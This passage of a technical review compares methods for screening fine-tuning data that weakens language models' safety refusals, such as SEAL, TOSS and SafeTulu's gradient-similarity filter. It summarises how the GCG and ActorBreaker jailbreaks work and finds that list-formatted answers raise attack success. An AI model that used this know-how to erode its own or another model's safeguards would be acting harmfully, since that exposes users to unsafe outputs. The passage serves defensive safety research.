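A harder problem is that the researchers normally used the most sensitive checkpoint but sometimes took a lower-ranked one when the top choice's scores failed to predict the damage consistently. They could only know this by training models on the ranked groups and testing them, which the score is supposed to make unnecessary. They label three of their 12 settings as using a lower-ranked checkpoint, but their own sensitivity rankings put the number at five, because two Llama-2 settings labeled as top-ranked use a checkpoint that ranks fifth. They also measured sensitivity on CategoricalHarmfulQA, their main test set.

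In ten of the 12 settings, the ASR fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest, but these choices probably make the result better than a developer could expect on new data. The test with an insensitive starting point is more reassuring. The ranking was much worse at finding the most harmful examples, but the five groups were still almost in order. Wang and colleagues describe the alternative only as "direction-insensitive states", so the test doesn't show how well the score would work on the original aligned model. They acknowledge that the method depends on the starting point and may not predict consistently even from the most sensitive one.

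### Comparing losses instead of parameters

The Taylor formula behind gradient matching also gives a simpler reading of SQSD. Let $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ be a starting model, $\theta_{\text{target}}$ a trained version of it, and $\theta'$ the result of one training step on $z$ from the starting model. Then

$$\left\langle \theta' - \theta_{\text{ref}},\ \theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{ref}} \right\rangle \approx \eta \left[ \ell(z; \theta_{\text{ref}}) - \ell(z; \theta_{\text{target}}) \right]$$

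A step on $z$ moves toward the target if the target has a lower loss on $z$. Using the harmful model as the target, then the safe model, and subtracting makes the loss of the starting model cancel:

$$\eta \left[ \ell(z; \theta_{\text{safety}}) - \ell(z; \theta_{\text{danger}}) \right]$$

Before scaling, an example gets a high score if the harmfully trained model gives the example's response a higher probability than the safety-trained model does. If the average loss per token is 2.0 under the safety-trained model and 1.5 under the harmfully trained model, the harmfully trained model makes each token about 1.65 times as likely on average.

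The approximation is much rougher here than for a single training step because the trained models are thousands of steps from the starting model. The derivation also assumes that both comparisons share a starting model. In practice, the danger gradient comes from a pilot checkpoint and the safety gradient from a steered model, so the first loss doesn't cancel exactly.

A developer who has the two trained models could skip the approximation and compare their losses directly. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, 2026) did something similar with a method called TOSS. They trained one reference model on harmful data and another on useful instruction data. Each token's score is its loss under the useful model minus its loss under the harmful one. They left the 10% of tokens with the highest scores out of the training loss and kept the rest of each response.

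Their results show how much such a score depends on its harmful reference. They measured safety with a win rate, the share of test prompts for which GPT-4o preferred the response of the model fine-tuned on filtered data to that of a model fine-tuned on all the data. A rate of 50% means no improvement. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, the win rate was about 70% when they trained the reference on 1,300 harmful examples, 56.0% with 1,000 and 43.8% with 500, which is worse than not filtering. Retraining the reference twice, each time adding the examples with the highest-scored tokens, brought all three to about 74%. The data being filtered was about a fifth harmful, so the added examples probably included many openly harmful ones, which would not be available in harmless data.

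### SEAL: learning a weight for each example

SQSD and TOSS use a formula to turn reference models into scores. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn the scores themselves. Each of the $N$ training examples gets an adjustable number $\omega_i$, and a softmax turns these numbers into positive weights $\sigma_i(\omega)$ that add up to 1. The aim is to find weights such that a model trained on the weighted data does well on a separate safe dataset. For any given $\omega$, let $\theta_\omega$ be the model with the lowest weighted training loss, $\sum_i \sigma_i(\omega)\, \ell(z^i; \theta)$. SEAL looks for the $\omega$ that gives this model the lowest average loss on the $M$ safe examples:

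$$\min_\omega \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \ell(z^m_{\text{safe}}; \theta_\omega)$$

This is a bilevel problem, because each choice of weights requires solving a whole training problem inside the main one. SEAL avoids this by training two copies of the model alongside the weights. At each step, the program draws one safe example and one candidate $z^j$ and makes three updates:

1. The main model $\theta$ takes a step on both examples. The safe one counts with weight $1 - \gamma$ and the candidate with weight $\gamma \sigma_j$.
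2. The auxiliary model $\hat\theta$ takes a step on the candidate only.
3. The numbers $\omega$ change according to the gap between the two models' losses on the candidate:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha \left[ \ell(z^j; \theta) - \ell(z^j; \hat\theta) \right] \nabla \sigma_j(\omega)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size. If the main model has a loss of 3.0 on a candidate and the auxiliary model has a loss of 1.0, learning the safe data has made the candidate harder to fit, so its weight falls. If the main model's loss is 1.0 and the auxiliary model's is 1.2, the weight rises a little. After two or three passes, the developer sorts the examples by weight, keeps about the top 80%, and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the aligned model on them.

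Keeping two copies of a large model takes a lot of memory, so the experiments used a version that drops the auxiliary model and sets its loss to zero. Shen and colleagues justify this by assuming that a large enough model could fit every example almost perfectly. That is doubtful for ordinary text, which can often continue in several ways. Setting the loss to zero also changes what the weights measure. In the example above, both weights would now fall, the first three times as fast as the second.

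In the main experiment, $\gamma$ was 0 in the first pass, 0.03 in the second and 0.06 in the third, so the model trained almost entirely on the safe data. In effect, the version that needs less compute ranks candidates by how badly a model trained on the safe data predicts them, so harmless text can rank low just because it is unusual. The lowest-ranked examples that Shen and colleagues print include advice on training a dog to attack people, but also a sentence giving the location of the European University Association's headquarters.

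### What SEAL achieves on harmless data

The main experiment filtered a mix of 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset and 22,000 potentially harmful ones. The safe dataset was another 112,000 examples from SlimOrca. The selector could therefore do well just by telling SlimOrca's text apart from the rest. It kept 80% of the data, close to the share that came from SlimOrca. In a separate test with only harmless data, Shen and colleagues filtered 49,900 general instructions and kept 90%. The table shows win rates, as judged by GPT-4, against a model fine-tuned on all the data. HH is a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the SlimOrca column measures usefulness.

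| Model and data | Selection | HH | HEx-PHI | SlimOrca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fifth harmful | Random | 50.78% | 56.31% | 50.80% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fifth harmful | SEAL | 60.22% | 69.29% | 53.88% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmless | Random | 50.16% | 53.48% | 48.75% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmless | SEAL | 52.03% | 52.58% | 49.84% |

SEAL clearly helped when a fifth of the data was harmful. On harmless data it was within two points of random selection on every test, and slightly worse on HEx-PHI. The safe dataset in that experiment was a cleaned version of Alpaca, which is a strange reference for safety because training on Alpaca weakens refusals.

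Win rates are also only a loose guide to refusals, because a model can win even when the other one also refuses. In an example from Shen and colleagues, both models decline to help with hacking, but the losing one adds that online tutorials teach how to do it.

Li, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on data that included harmless examples already known to weaken refusals. The two methods had nearly equal win rates on HEx-PHI, 55.57% for SEAL and 55.75% for TOSS. When the data included openly harmful examples, SEAL's win rate had been 68.83% and TOSS's 87.54%.

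Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test that is closer to real screening. For each of several methods, they used the model to be fine-tuned to find the riskiest fifth of Dolly, dropped it, and measured the ASR on HEx-PHI with GPT-4o as the judge. Their own method is also called DataShield, but it differs from Zhang and colleagues' method.

| Model | No filtering | SEAL | Bidirectional anchoring | LARF |
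|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% | 24.1% | 19.2% | 15.3% |
| Phi-3-medium | 64.5% | 24.3% | 21.5% | 20.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 55.1% | 26.2% | 18.5% | 16.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.2% | 23.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |

SEAL reduced the attack success rate for every model, so its ranking contains information about mostly harmless data. But the methods that need no training did better in all four cases.

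One possible reason is that a few examples hold much of the weight. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found that 5% of the examples held 42% of the total weight after SEAL's training on the SlimOrca mixture. Small weights can still rank examples correctly, but the softmax shrinks the updates to a weight as the weight itself shrinks, so an example whose weight has fallen close to zero can barely move in the ranking.

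Shi and colleagues added an entropy term, which penalizes uneven weights, and the top 5% of examples' share of the total weight fell to 13%. They compared this version with SEAL on 25,000 medical answers, 5,000 of them known to be unsafe. After training on the 80% that each method ranked highest, Llama-3.1 answered 69.3% of patients' test questions safely with the new version and 64.7% with SEAL, compared with 62.9% for random selection. For Qwen3, the figures were 85.6%, 82.6% and 81.8%. The gains over SEAL come from a single random seed and from data with openly unsafe answers, so they are weak evidence about harmless examples.

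### What each method has to train

| Method | Training needed before scoring | Work for each example |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional anchoring | None | One gradient |
| LARF | None | One forward pass |
| TOSS | One model on harmful data, one on useful data | Two forward passes |
| SQSD | One model on harmful data, one on safety preferences, one pilot on harmless data | Two gradients, from different models |
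| SEAL | One model on the safe data and the candidates together, plus a weight for each candidate | None, because the weights are the scores |

Wang and colleagues give no timings, but SQSD's three runs add up to about 19,000 steps with batches of eight, or roughly three passes over Alpaca. A developer can reuse SQSD's directions and starting points to score new examples, whereas SEAL learns weights only for the examples it trains on, so a new batch of data needs a new run. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, training SEAL's selector took 14 to 20 hours even with a smaller model, compared with 16 hours to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter target on all the data.

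The SEAL paper reports that keeping only 20% of the data would bring the total time back down to about 17 hours, with a safety win rate 14.5 points higher than training on all of it. But keeping a random 20% raised the win rate by 15.2 points without any selector. SEAL had a safety advantage when 80% of the data was kept, raising the win rate by 15.7 to 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection.

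## Filtering a dataset of a million examples by gradient similarity

Bidirectional anchoring took 3.5 hours to score 10,000 examples on one GPU. At that rate, a million examples would take about two weeks. The mixtures that developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant are now about that large. Reddy and colleagues used a method called SimpleLoRIF to score one of them, the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, in 61 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. Like gradient matching, SimpleLoRIF compares each example's gradient with the gradients of unsafe answers. It saves time and storage by compressing the gradients heavily and computing only part of each one.

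### Compressing a gradient to 64 numbers per matrix

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) shows how to store a compressed gradient for each of several million examples, so that a developer can look up which ones influenced a given answer. SimpleLoRIF is a simplified version of that method.

Both methods rely on the fact that the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, $\sum_t \delta_t h_t^\top$, where $h_t$ is the matrix's input activations at token $t$ and $\delta_t$ is the error vector from the backward pass.

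The first step is a two-sided random projection. Two fixed random matrices, $P_{\text{out}}$ and $P_{\text{in}}$, shorten every $\delta_t$ and every $h_t$ to 32 numbers before the program multiplies them:

$$M = \sum_t \left( P_{\text{out}}^\top \delta_t \right) \left( P_{\text{in}}^\top h_t \right)^\top$$

The result is a 32 × 32 matrix with 1,024 entries, and the program never has to build the full gradient. Random projection preserves inner products on average, so two similar gradients should remain similar after projection.

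The second step replaces $M$ with its closest rank-1 approximation, $u v^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have 32 entries each. This cuts the storage from 1,024 numbers to 64. The approximation is accurate to the extent that the terms for different tokens are similar, since one pair of vectors must represent the whole sum.

The similarity of two examples is then a sum over the weight matrices $\ell$:

$$s(z, z') = \sum_\ell \left( u_\ell \cdot u'_\ell \right) \left( v_\ell \cdot v'_\ell \right)$$

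The product $(u \cdot u')(v \cdot v')$ equals the inner product of the two approximated gradients, $uv^\top$ and $u'v'^\top$, so the program doesn't need to rebuild them. For example, let $u = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 1)$ for one example, and $u' = (2, 1)$ and $v' = (1, 1)$ for another. The formula gives $4 \times 4 = 16$. The full matrices have rows $(3, 1)$ and $(6, 2)$ for the first example and $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ for the second. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results also gives $6 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 16$.

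Reddy and colleagues computed the gradients with Qwen 3 0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters. At two bytes per entry, one full gradient would take 1.2 gigabytes of storage, and the gradients for the whole dataset would take about 1,100 terabytes. If the compressed version covers all seven weight matrices in each of four blocks (a block is one attention part and one feed-forward part), it has 1,792 numbers per example and takes 3.4 gigabytes for the whole dataset.

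When Li, Le and colleagues tested the rank-1 approximation on OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, it kept only 31% to 39% of the squared size of the projected gradients. They still recommend it because, for the same storage, larger projections at rank 1 gave better results in their tests than smaller ones stored more exactly.

### Leaving out the curvature correction

Like other influence functions, LoRIF puts an inverse Hessian between the two gradients instead of taking their plain inner product. It approximates the Hessian from the training set's gradients. In effect, it divides each direction's contribution to the inner product by the sum of the squared training gradients in that direction, plus a constant $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the contribution is divided by 100 if that sum is 99, and by 2 if it is 1. What nearly all examples have in common therefore counts for much less.

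Reddy and colleagues dropped this correction. They argue that they only need to rank examples, so they don't need accurate estimates of influence. But the correction changes the ranking too. Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 100 random halves of a text dataset and checked how well each method's scores predicted the order of the models' results. The rank correlation was 0.312 with a curvature correction and 0.058 with a plain inner product of the same stored gradients. (A cosine similarity of final-layer hidden states, the kind that representation matching uses, got 0.010.)

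The gap was smaller in a test of only the top-ranked examples, which is closer to what a filter needs. Li, Le and colleagues took the examples ranked as most influential for an answer, trained OLMo-3-7B on them for one step, and measured how much more likely the answer became. The increase was 0.546% with the correction and 0.411% without it. The plain inner product in these tests lacked the normalization that SimpleLoRIF applies, so the gap for SimpleLoRIF may be smaller.

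### Stopping after four blocks

The backward pass normally takes about twice as long as the forward pass. It runs from the model's output back to the input, so it can stop early if the score uses only the last few blocks. Reddy and colleagues used the last four. For Qwen 3 0.6B, which has 28 blocks, this cuts the computation per example from about three forward passes to about 1.3. It also frees memory for larger batches, because the program keeps activations only for those four blocks. Reddy and colleagues report a 91.53% speedup over using every block.

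They chose the number of blocks using a mathematics task. They trained a model on math problems, recorded which test problems it newly solved, and scored each test problem by its highest gradient similarity to any training problem. They then calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen newly solved problem scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the rest. An uninformative score gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and six or eight blocks were hardly better than four.

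This modest result, from a task unrelated to refusals, shows that four blocks lose little compared with eight, but not that the score can find data that weakens safety. In the same experiments, the size of the projection hardly mattered, whereas in the LoRIF experiments larger projections were much better. Smaller embedding models also lost too much quality, yet Reddy and colleagues scored Tulu 3 with a model smaller than any they later trained. Their results after filtering the data are a better test of the method.

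### Building SafeTulu

Tulu 3 is a public mixture of instructions and answers that Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (*Tülu 3*, 2024) assembled to turn pretrained models into assistants. It includes math, code, conversations and about 111,000 examples meant to teach safe behavior.

As their harmful reference, Reddy and colleagues used the 43,469 unsafe answers in SafeRLHF, a dataset of prompts whose answers carry safety labels. That is thousands of times more than the ten anchors in gradient matching. Instead of averaging them all, they grouped them into clusters with similar gradients. The score of a training example $x$ against a cluster $c$ is its average similarity to the cluster's members:

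$$\text{score}(x, c) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{t \in c} s(x, t)$$

The score is normalized for gradient size, and each example keeps its score for the nearest cluster. An example can therefore rank high because it resembles one kind of unsafe answer, even if it is unlike the others. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and called the remainder SafeTulu.

They trained Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Olmo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on it. For comparison, they trained each model on all of Tulu 3 and on three other versions with 20% removed. One removed examples at random, one used a language-model judge, and one used bidirectional anchoring. Every result is the average of three training runs.

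### Results under attack

The tests use two attacks to deliver 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and a HarmBench classifier decides whether a response is unsafe. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of tokens to each request and uses the model's gradients to adjust the string until the model is likely to comply. ActorBreaker starts a conversation with harmless questions about related people and objects and moves step by step toward the harmful request. It succeeds if any response in the conversation is unsafe. The ASRs below measure resistance to deliberate attacks, while most of the earlier experiments asked plain harmful questions. Standard errors are in parentheses, in percentage points.

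| Model and attack | No filter | Random | Judge | Bidirectional anchoring | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, GCG | 47.7% (0.7) | 52.0% (2.1) | 47.3% (1.2) | 46.3% (2.6) | 37.0% (1.5) |
| Llama 1B, GCG | 38.0% (1.5) | 40.0% (0.6) | 39.0% (1.6) | 35.3% (2.0) | 30.3% (0.3) |
| Olmo 1B, GCG | 48.3% (0.3) | 48.0% (1.0) | 46.3% (2.3) | 49.0% (1.2) | 41.3% (2.4) |
| Llama 8B, GCG | 11.7% (0.3) | 9.7% (0.7) | 8.7% (0.7) | 9.3% (0.7) | 7.0% (0.6) |
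| Qwen 1.7B, ActorBreaker | 43.0% (4.4) | 41.7% (2.7) | 39.7% (0.9) | 42.0% (2.6) | 36.3% (1.2) |
| Llama 1B, ActorBreaker | 42.7% (0.7) | 43.3% (2.0) | 41.7% (0.3) | 43.3% (1.5) | 39.7% (0.3) |
| Olmo 1B, ActorBreaker | 47.0% (1.2) | 46.0% (0.6) | 45.7% (0.3) | 46.7% (0.7) | 43.3% (1.2) |
| Llama 8B, ActorBreaker | 41.7% (1.5) | 43.7% (1.2) | 43.3% (1.5) | 41.3% (0.9) | 37.7% (2.3) |

SafeTulu gave the lowest ASR in all eight rows, which is unlikely to be luck. Reddy and colleagues report that SafeTulu reduces the success of GCG "by up to 22%". This is a relative reduction, from the result for Qwen, whose ASR fell 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. The drop was 7.7 points for the small Llama, 7.0 for Olmo and 4.7 for the larger Llama. Against ActorBreaker, the drop was between 3.0 and 6.7 points, and the filtered models still gave an unsafe response to more than a third of the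 requests.

With 100 requests, each percentage point is one request. For Llama 8B under GCG, SafeTulu and random removal differ by fewer than three requests, and removing any 20% of the data seemed to help a little. The evidence for that model is therefore weaker than the 40% relative drop suggests.

### Effects on usefulness

The next table gives scores in percent, first for models trained on all of Tulu 3, then for models trained on SafeTulu. MMLU-Pro tests general knowledge, IFEval tests instruction following, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, MBPP tests coding, and MedQA tests medical knowledge. The OR-Bench score is the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that the model refuses, so lower is better.

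| Model | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MBPP | MedQA | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 19.8 / 22.4 | 37.2 / 46.1 | 52.6 / 58.1 | 26.3 / 32.7 | 37.8 / 40.2 | 24.1 / 27.1 | 65.3 / 65.1 |
| Llama 1B | 15.3 / 15.8 | 43.8 / 43.4 | 33.4 / 32.6 | 14.3 / 14.7 | 24.9 / 25.6 | 19.3 / 19.8 | 70.9 / 67.1 |
| Olmo 1B | 14.4 / 13.6 | 38.0 / 38.0 | 35.2 / 36.7 | 9.9 / 9.1 | 12.7 / 12.7 | 22.6 / 23.0 | 49.5 / 51.1 |
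| Llama 8B | 29.3 / 31.6 | 66.9 / 66.1 | 68.5 / 67.5 | 40.0 / 41.7 | 55.3 / 55.2 | 45.1 / 45.9 | 68.6 / 66.5 |

Filtering barely reduced performance on these tests. The small models' MedQA scores are close to chance, so a loss couldn't have shown up there, but Qwen's and Llama 8B's coding and math scores are high enough that it could have. The apparent gains for Qwen probably have little to do with which examples were removed. The unfiltered runs varied a great deal (the standard error on IFEval was 7.4 points), and removing examples at random raised the IFEval score to 45.2%, nearly as much as SafeTulu did.

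OR-Bench matters most for interpreting the ASRs, because a model can resist attacks simply by refusing more of everything. Refusal rates on harmless requests hardly changed, so over-refusal doesn't explain SafeTulu's advantage.

### Why the judge did so little

The judge, Qwen 3 8B, rated each example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), using a rubric that Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) wrote for filtering pretraining text, and the 20% with the worst ratings were dropped. Reddy and colleagues conclude that a gradient score detects something that a content-based judge misses. The result agrees with the experiments in which safety classifiers flagged none of the damaging harmless examples, but the comparison is less informative than it seems.

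The judge's six-point scale produced many ties, which Reddy and colleagues broke at random. The judge-based filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of nearly every math, code, table and science subset in Tulu 3. Reddy and colleagues interpret these similar rates as a sign that the judge detects only surface content. A simpler explanation is that the judge rated almost everything in those subsets 0, and random tie-breaking removed about 15.5% of all examples rated 0. If so, the judge rated only about 5% of Tulu 3 as even slightly unsafe, and roughly three quarters of the removed examples were chosen at random from those rated 0.

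The results at other removal fractions fit this reading. They give the ASR under GCG for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% (1.5) | 38.0% (1.5) |
| 5% | 36.3% (1.9) | 35.0% (1.5) |
| 10% | 35.0% (1.5) | 33.7% (1.2) |
| 20% | 39.0% (1.6) | 30.3% (0.3) |
| 40% | 43.0% (2.5) | 39.0% (0.6) |

At 5% and 10%, where the judge still had some flagged examples to remove, the two methods differed by at most 1.3 points, less than the standard error. The gradient score pulled ahead only at 20%, by 8.7 points. Its best result was 4.7 points better than the judge's best, so it probably contains extra information, though much less than the gap at 20% suggests.

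Removing 40% by gradient similarity undid the whole gain. Reddy and colleagues suggest that at that point the filter has already removed the harmful data and has started to remove examples that support safety. They used the best fraction for SafeTulu and measured it with the same attack. A developer with another dataset wouldn't know how much to remove without training and attacking several models.

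Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, got the opposite ordering of methods on data that was openly bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture made a model give broadly harmful answers 18.7% of the time. They then removed half of the data with each method and retrained:

| Method | Harmful answers after retraining | Share of the bad examples removed |
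|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.9% | 50.3% |
| EK-FAC (influence functions) | 12.2% | 70.8% |
| Activation similarity | 6.1% | 67.6% |
| Probe on activations | 2.7% | 76.4% |
| Language-model judge | 0.0% | 97.3% |

Here the judge was nearly perfect, while the gradient method barely beat random removal even with a curvature correction. A judge is the better tool when the text itself is bad. EK-FAC also took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs to process 25,000 examples. SimpleLoRIF processed nearly 40 times as many in half the time, though with a much smaller model.

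### A score without refusal anchors

SimpleLoRIF measures only similarity to unsafe answers. That design ranked Alpaca and Dolly badly in the experiments of He and colleagues, who fixed it by subtracting similarity to refusals (bidirectional anchoring). In the SafeTulu experiments, the unsafe-only design did better. SafeTulu had the lowest ASR in all eight rows of the table, while bidirectional anchoring beat random removal in only four.

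The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Reddy and colleagues changed the older method when they re-implemented it. For harmful anchors, they averaged unsafe SafeRLHF answers on every topic into one vector, while the original used ten requests from a single category. Their safe anchors were safe-labeled SafeRLHF answers to the same prompts, which aren't always refusals. SafeTulu's advantage could therefore come from the clusters, but they didn't test a version of SimpleLoRIF with both clusters and refusal anchors, which could have settled the question. They also didn't train models on the lowest-scored examples, the test that revealed the problem in 2024.

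Without refusal anchors, SimpleLoRIF removed many examples that teach the model when to refuse. It removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two such subsets of 50,000 examples each. Together they make up about a tenth of Tulu 3 but a fifth of everything removed. One of the removed examples is a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. Subtracting the refusals would cancel much of what a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request have in common, and the curvature correction might also have reduced it, but SimpleLoRIF does neither.

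Removing these examples should make a model less safe. Lambert and colleagues found that training without the safety subsets lowered a model's average safety score from 93.1 to 74.7. Ai2, which produced both Tulu 3 and WildJailbreak, reports that training on WildJailbreak makes models substantially safer. Rosser and Lee found that refusal was the only behavior they could reliably remove by filtering out the examples most associated with it. For other habits, such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, removing the top 10% or 25% of examples rarely worked better than removing random ones. When they added the refusal-related examples to a dataset of only coding problems, the model learned to refuse again.

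SafeTulu's models became harder to attack even though they were trained on about 40,000 fewer safety examples. The remaining 60% may have been enough, or many of the removed examples may have been compliant answers to suspicious-looking requests, which both subsets also contain. Losing refusals could also explain why removing 40% of the data did not help. Reddy and colleagues could separate these effects by filtering only the non-safety subsets, which might give a larger gain than SafeTulu's.

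### Base models or aligned models

Reddy and colleagues present their work as a way to prevent fine-tuning from eroding safety. They don't say whether they started from aligned models or from base models, which have only had pretraining, so it's unclear whether the experiment tests this.

The four models were probably base models. The paper names them without the label "Instruct", which it uses for the aligned models in its other experiments. Lambert and colleagues also designed Tulu 3 for base models. The Llama 8B trained on all of Tulu 3 scored 66.9% on IFEval and 68.5% on GSM8K, below the scores that Lambert and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This isn't proof, because fine-tuning an aligned model could also have lowered its scores.

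If the models were base models, they had no refusal training to lose and learned to refuse from Tulu 3. In that case, the experiment shows that a model learns to resist attacks better when the examples most similar to unsafe answers are left out. This is useful to anyone who builds an assistant from scratch, but it is only indirect evidence about benign fine-tuning, in which an aligned model trains on data that contains no safety examples. The removal tests with LARF and with Zhang and colleagues' DataShield address that case directly.

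The results don't include an ASR for any model before training. If the models were already aligned at that point, we can't tell whether training on Tulu 3 weakened their defenses or how much of any damage SafeTulu prevented.

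## What the flagged examples have in common

A risk score ranks examples but doesn't explain the ranking, so several groups have read the top-ranked examples to look for patterns. He et al. also rewrote ordinary data to test whether one of these patterns weakens refusals on its own.

### Lists and arithmetic

When He and colleagues read the 100 examples that each of their scores ranked highest, they found mostly numbered lists, bullet points and arithmetic. Representation matching on Alpaca selected only lists and bullet points, such as five ways to stay motivated or four tips for saving money. The gradient score's selections were more varied. With anchors about illegal activities, 45 of the 100 Alpaca prompts were requests for lists, and many others were requests for multi-step processes. With anchors about hate speech, 32 of the 100 were math or unit-conversion questions. In Dolly, about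 half of the top answers began as a list, including one with numbered steps for brewing tea.

The anchors therefore partly determine which patterns appear. Instructions for committing a crime often come as a series of steps, which may be why anchors about illegal activities tended to flag lists.

To test whether these formats weaken refusals even when no score is used to select the examples, He and colleagues searched Alpaca for list and math examples using keywords such as "Give a list of" and "Calculate". They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random examples of each kind. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, with standard deviations in parentheses.

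| Training data (100 Alpaca examples) | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random examples | 13.0% (8.6) |
| Random list examples | 39.4% (7.0) |
| Random math examples | 56.3% (10.0) |
| Random examples, answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% (5.4) |

Both formats weakened refusals far more than random data did. But the 100 examples that representation matching selected, all of them lists, gave an ASR of 71.0%, compared with 39.4% for random lists. The score must therefore depend on something besides the format.

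### Rewriting ordinary answers as lists

Examples that ask for a list differ from random ones in topic as well as format, so we can't tell from the keyword samples which difference matters. For a better test, shown in the last row of the table, He and colleagues took randomly selected examples and rewrote only the answers as lists or bullet points, for instance by adding "1." at the start. The ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%, a much larger difference than the variation between runs. This is the clearest evidence that a surface feature of harmless data can weaken refusals.

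The rewritten answers also did more damage than answers to questions that asked for a list. This is probably because an aligned model already tends to write a list when asked for one, so it learns little from those examples, while rewritten answers teach it to begin with "1." whatever the question. Nearly all the harmful answers that He and colleagues print are numbered lists, which fits this explanation. However, the requests they print mostly ask for steps or a tutorial, which suits a list. The effect could be smaller for requests that call for another format, such as a threatening letter, and the results don't separate the two kinds of request.

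### How much the training settings matter

He and colleagues found that training on 100 random GSM8K math problems raised the ASR to 41.0%. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained the same model on GSM8K for three passes, and the ASR rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. They used a lower learning rate ($2 \times 10^{-5}$ against $5 \times 10^{-5}$), larger batches (64 against 20), a different test set (HEx-PHI) and a stronger judge. Under these settings, math did the least damage of three datasets, with an ASR of 23.4% after training on summaries of chat conversations and 15.4% after training on database queries.

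Batch size probably explains part of the difference. When He and colleagues trained on the 100 GSM8K problems that their score ranked riskiest, batches of 50 did much less damage than batches of 10 or 20. A developer who trains on arithmetic in larger batches may therefore see little effect.

He and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of harmful examples and those of other data, which was 0.05 for lists, 0.01 for GSM8K and −0.04 for random examples. All three are within about 3 degrees of perpendicular to the harmful gradient. Such small values can still matter, because the similarity between two random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.00001. The positive values for lists and math also agree with the theory that training on them makes harmful answers more likely. But the values don't track the damage closely,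 since random GSM8K problems and random lists gave almost the same ASR.

### Patterns in the data that SafeTulu leaves out

Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in the examples they removed from Tulu 3 to make SafeTulu. Within each subset of the data, they found the words that were unusually common in either the removed or the kept examples. They then calculated how often the filter removed examples with a given feature, relative to the subset's average. In the table, 1 means the average removal rate for that subset.

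| Subset | Feature | Relative removal rate |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath (math, some solved with Python) | Error message from failed code | 1.71 |
| PersonaHub (varied synthetic tasks) | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 |
| PersonaHub | Modeling with calculus | 0.51 |
| CodeAlpaca (coding) | Discussion of software architecture | 1.75 |
| CodeAlpaca | Runnable code in the answer | 0.89 |
| Math problems with personas | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 |
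| WildChat (real conversations) | English | 1.46 |
| Aya (multilingual) | English | 1.73 |

Reddy and colleagues suggest that three kinds of data may weaken refusals and deserve more study. The first is tool-execution failures, where the model runs code, gets an error and carries on. The second is narrative arithmetic, where the answer works through a word problem in prose instead of setting up equations. The third is direct answers to simple requests, which might teach a general habit of immediate compliance. They stress that these patterns are only suggestive. They didn't train models on any of these kinds of data separately, so the patterns show what the score flags, not what weakens refusals. Filtering with the same score also removed plain refusals.

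The evidence is strongest for narrative arithmetic, because GSM8K consists of such word problems and weakened refusals in He and colleagues' experiments. The evidence for tool failures is weaker. The filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, so a relative rate of 1.71 means it removed about 13% of the examples with errors, less than the 20% it removed from Tulu 3 as a whole. None of the three math subsets lost more than 19.4%, so unlike the 2024 scores, this score doesn't single out mathematics.

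Some of the data supports the idea that direct answers are risky, and the rest contradicts it. In PersonaHub, the filter tended to remove simple coding tasks, but in CodeAlpaca it tended to remove general discussions and keep answers with runnable code.

The filter also removed English examples more often than those in other languages, although earlier research found that fine-tuning on other languages can weaken safety. Reddy and colleagues suggest that Tulu 3's unusually clean data may explain this. A simpler possibility is that the unsafe reference answers are in English, so the gradients of English examples are more similar to theirs regardless of risk.

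### Open-ended questions and the conflict over length

Zhang and colleagues compared the 1,000 Dolly examples that their method, DataShield, ranked as riskiest with the 1,000 it ranked as safest. Dolly labels each example by task type. The risky group contained a much larger share of brainstorming and open-ended questions, and its answers were longer. The safe group consisted mostly of classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage. The pattern was the same for Llama3, Llama3.1 and Qwen2.5.

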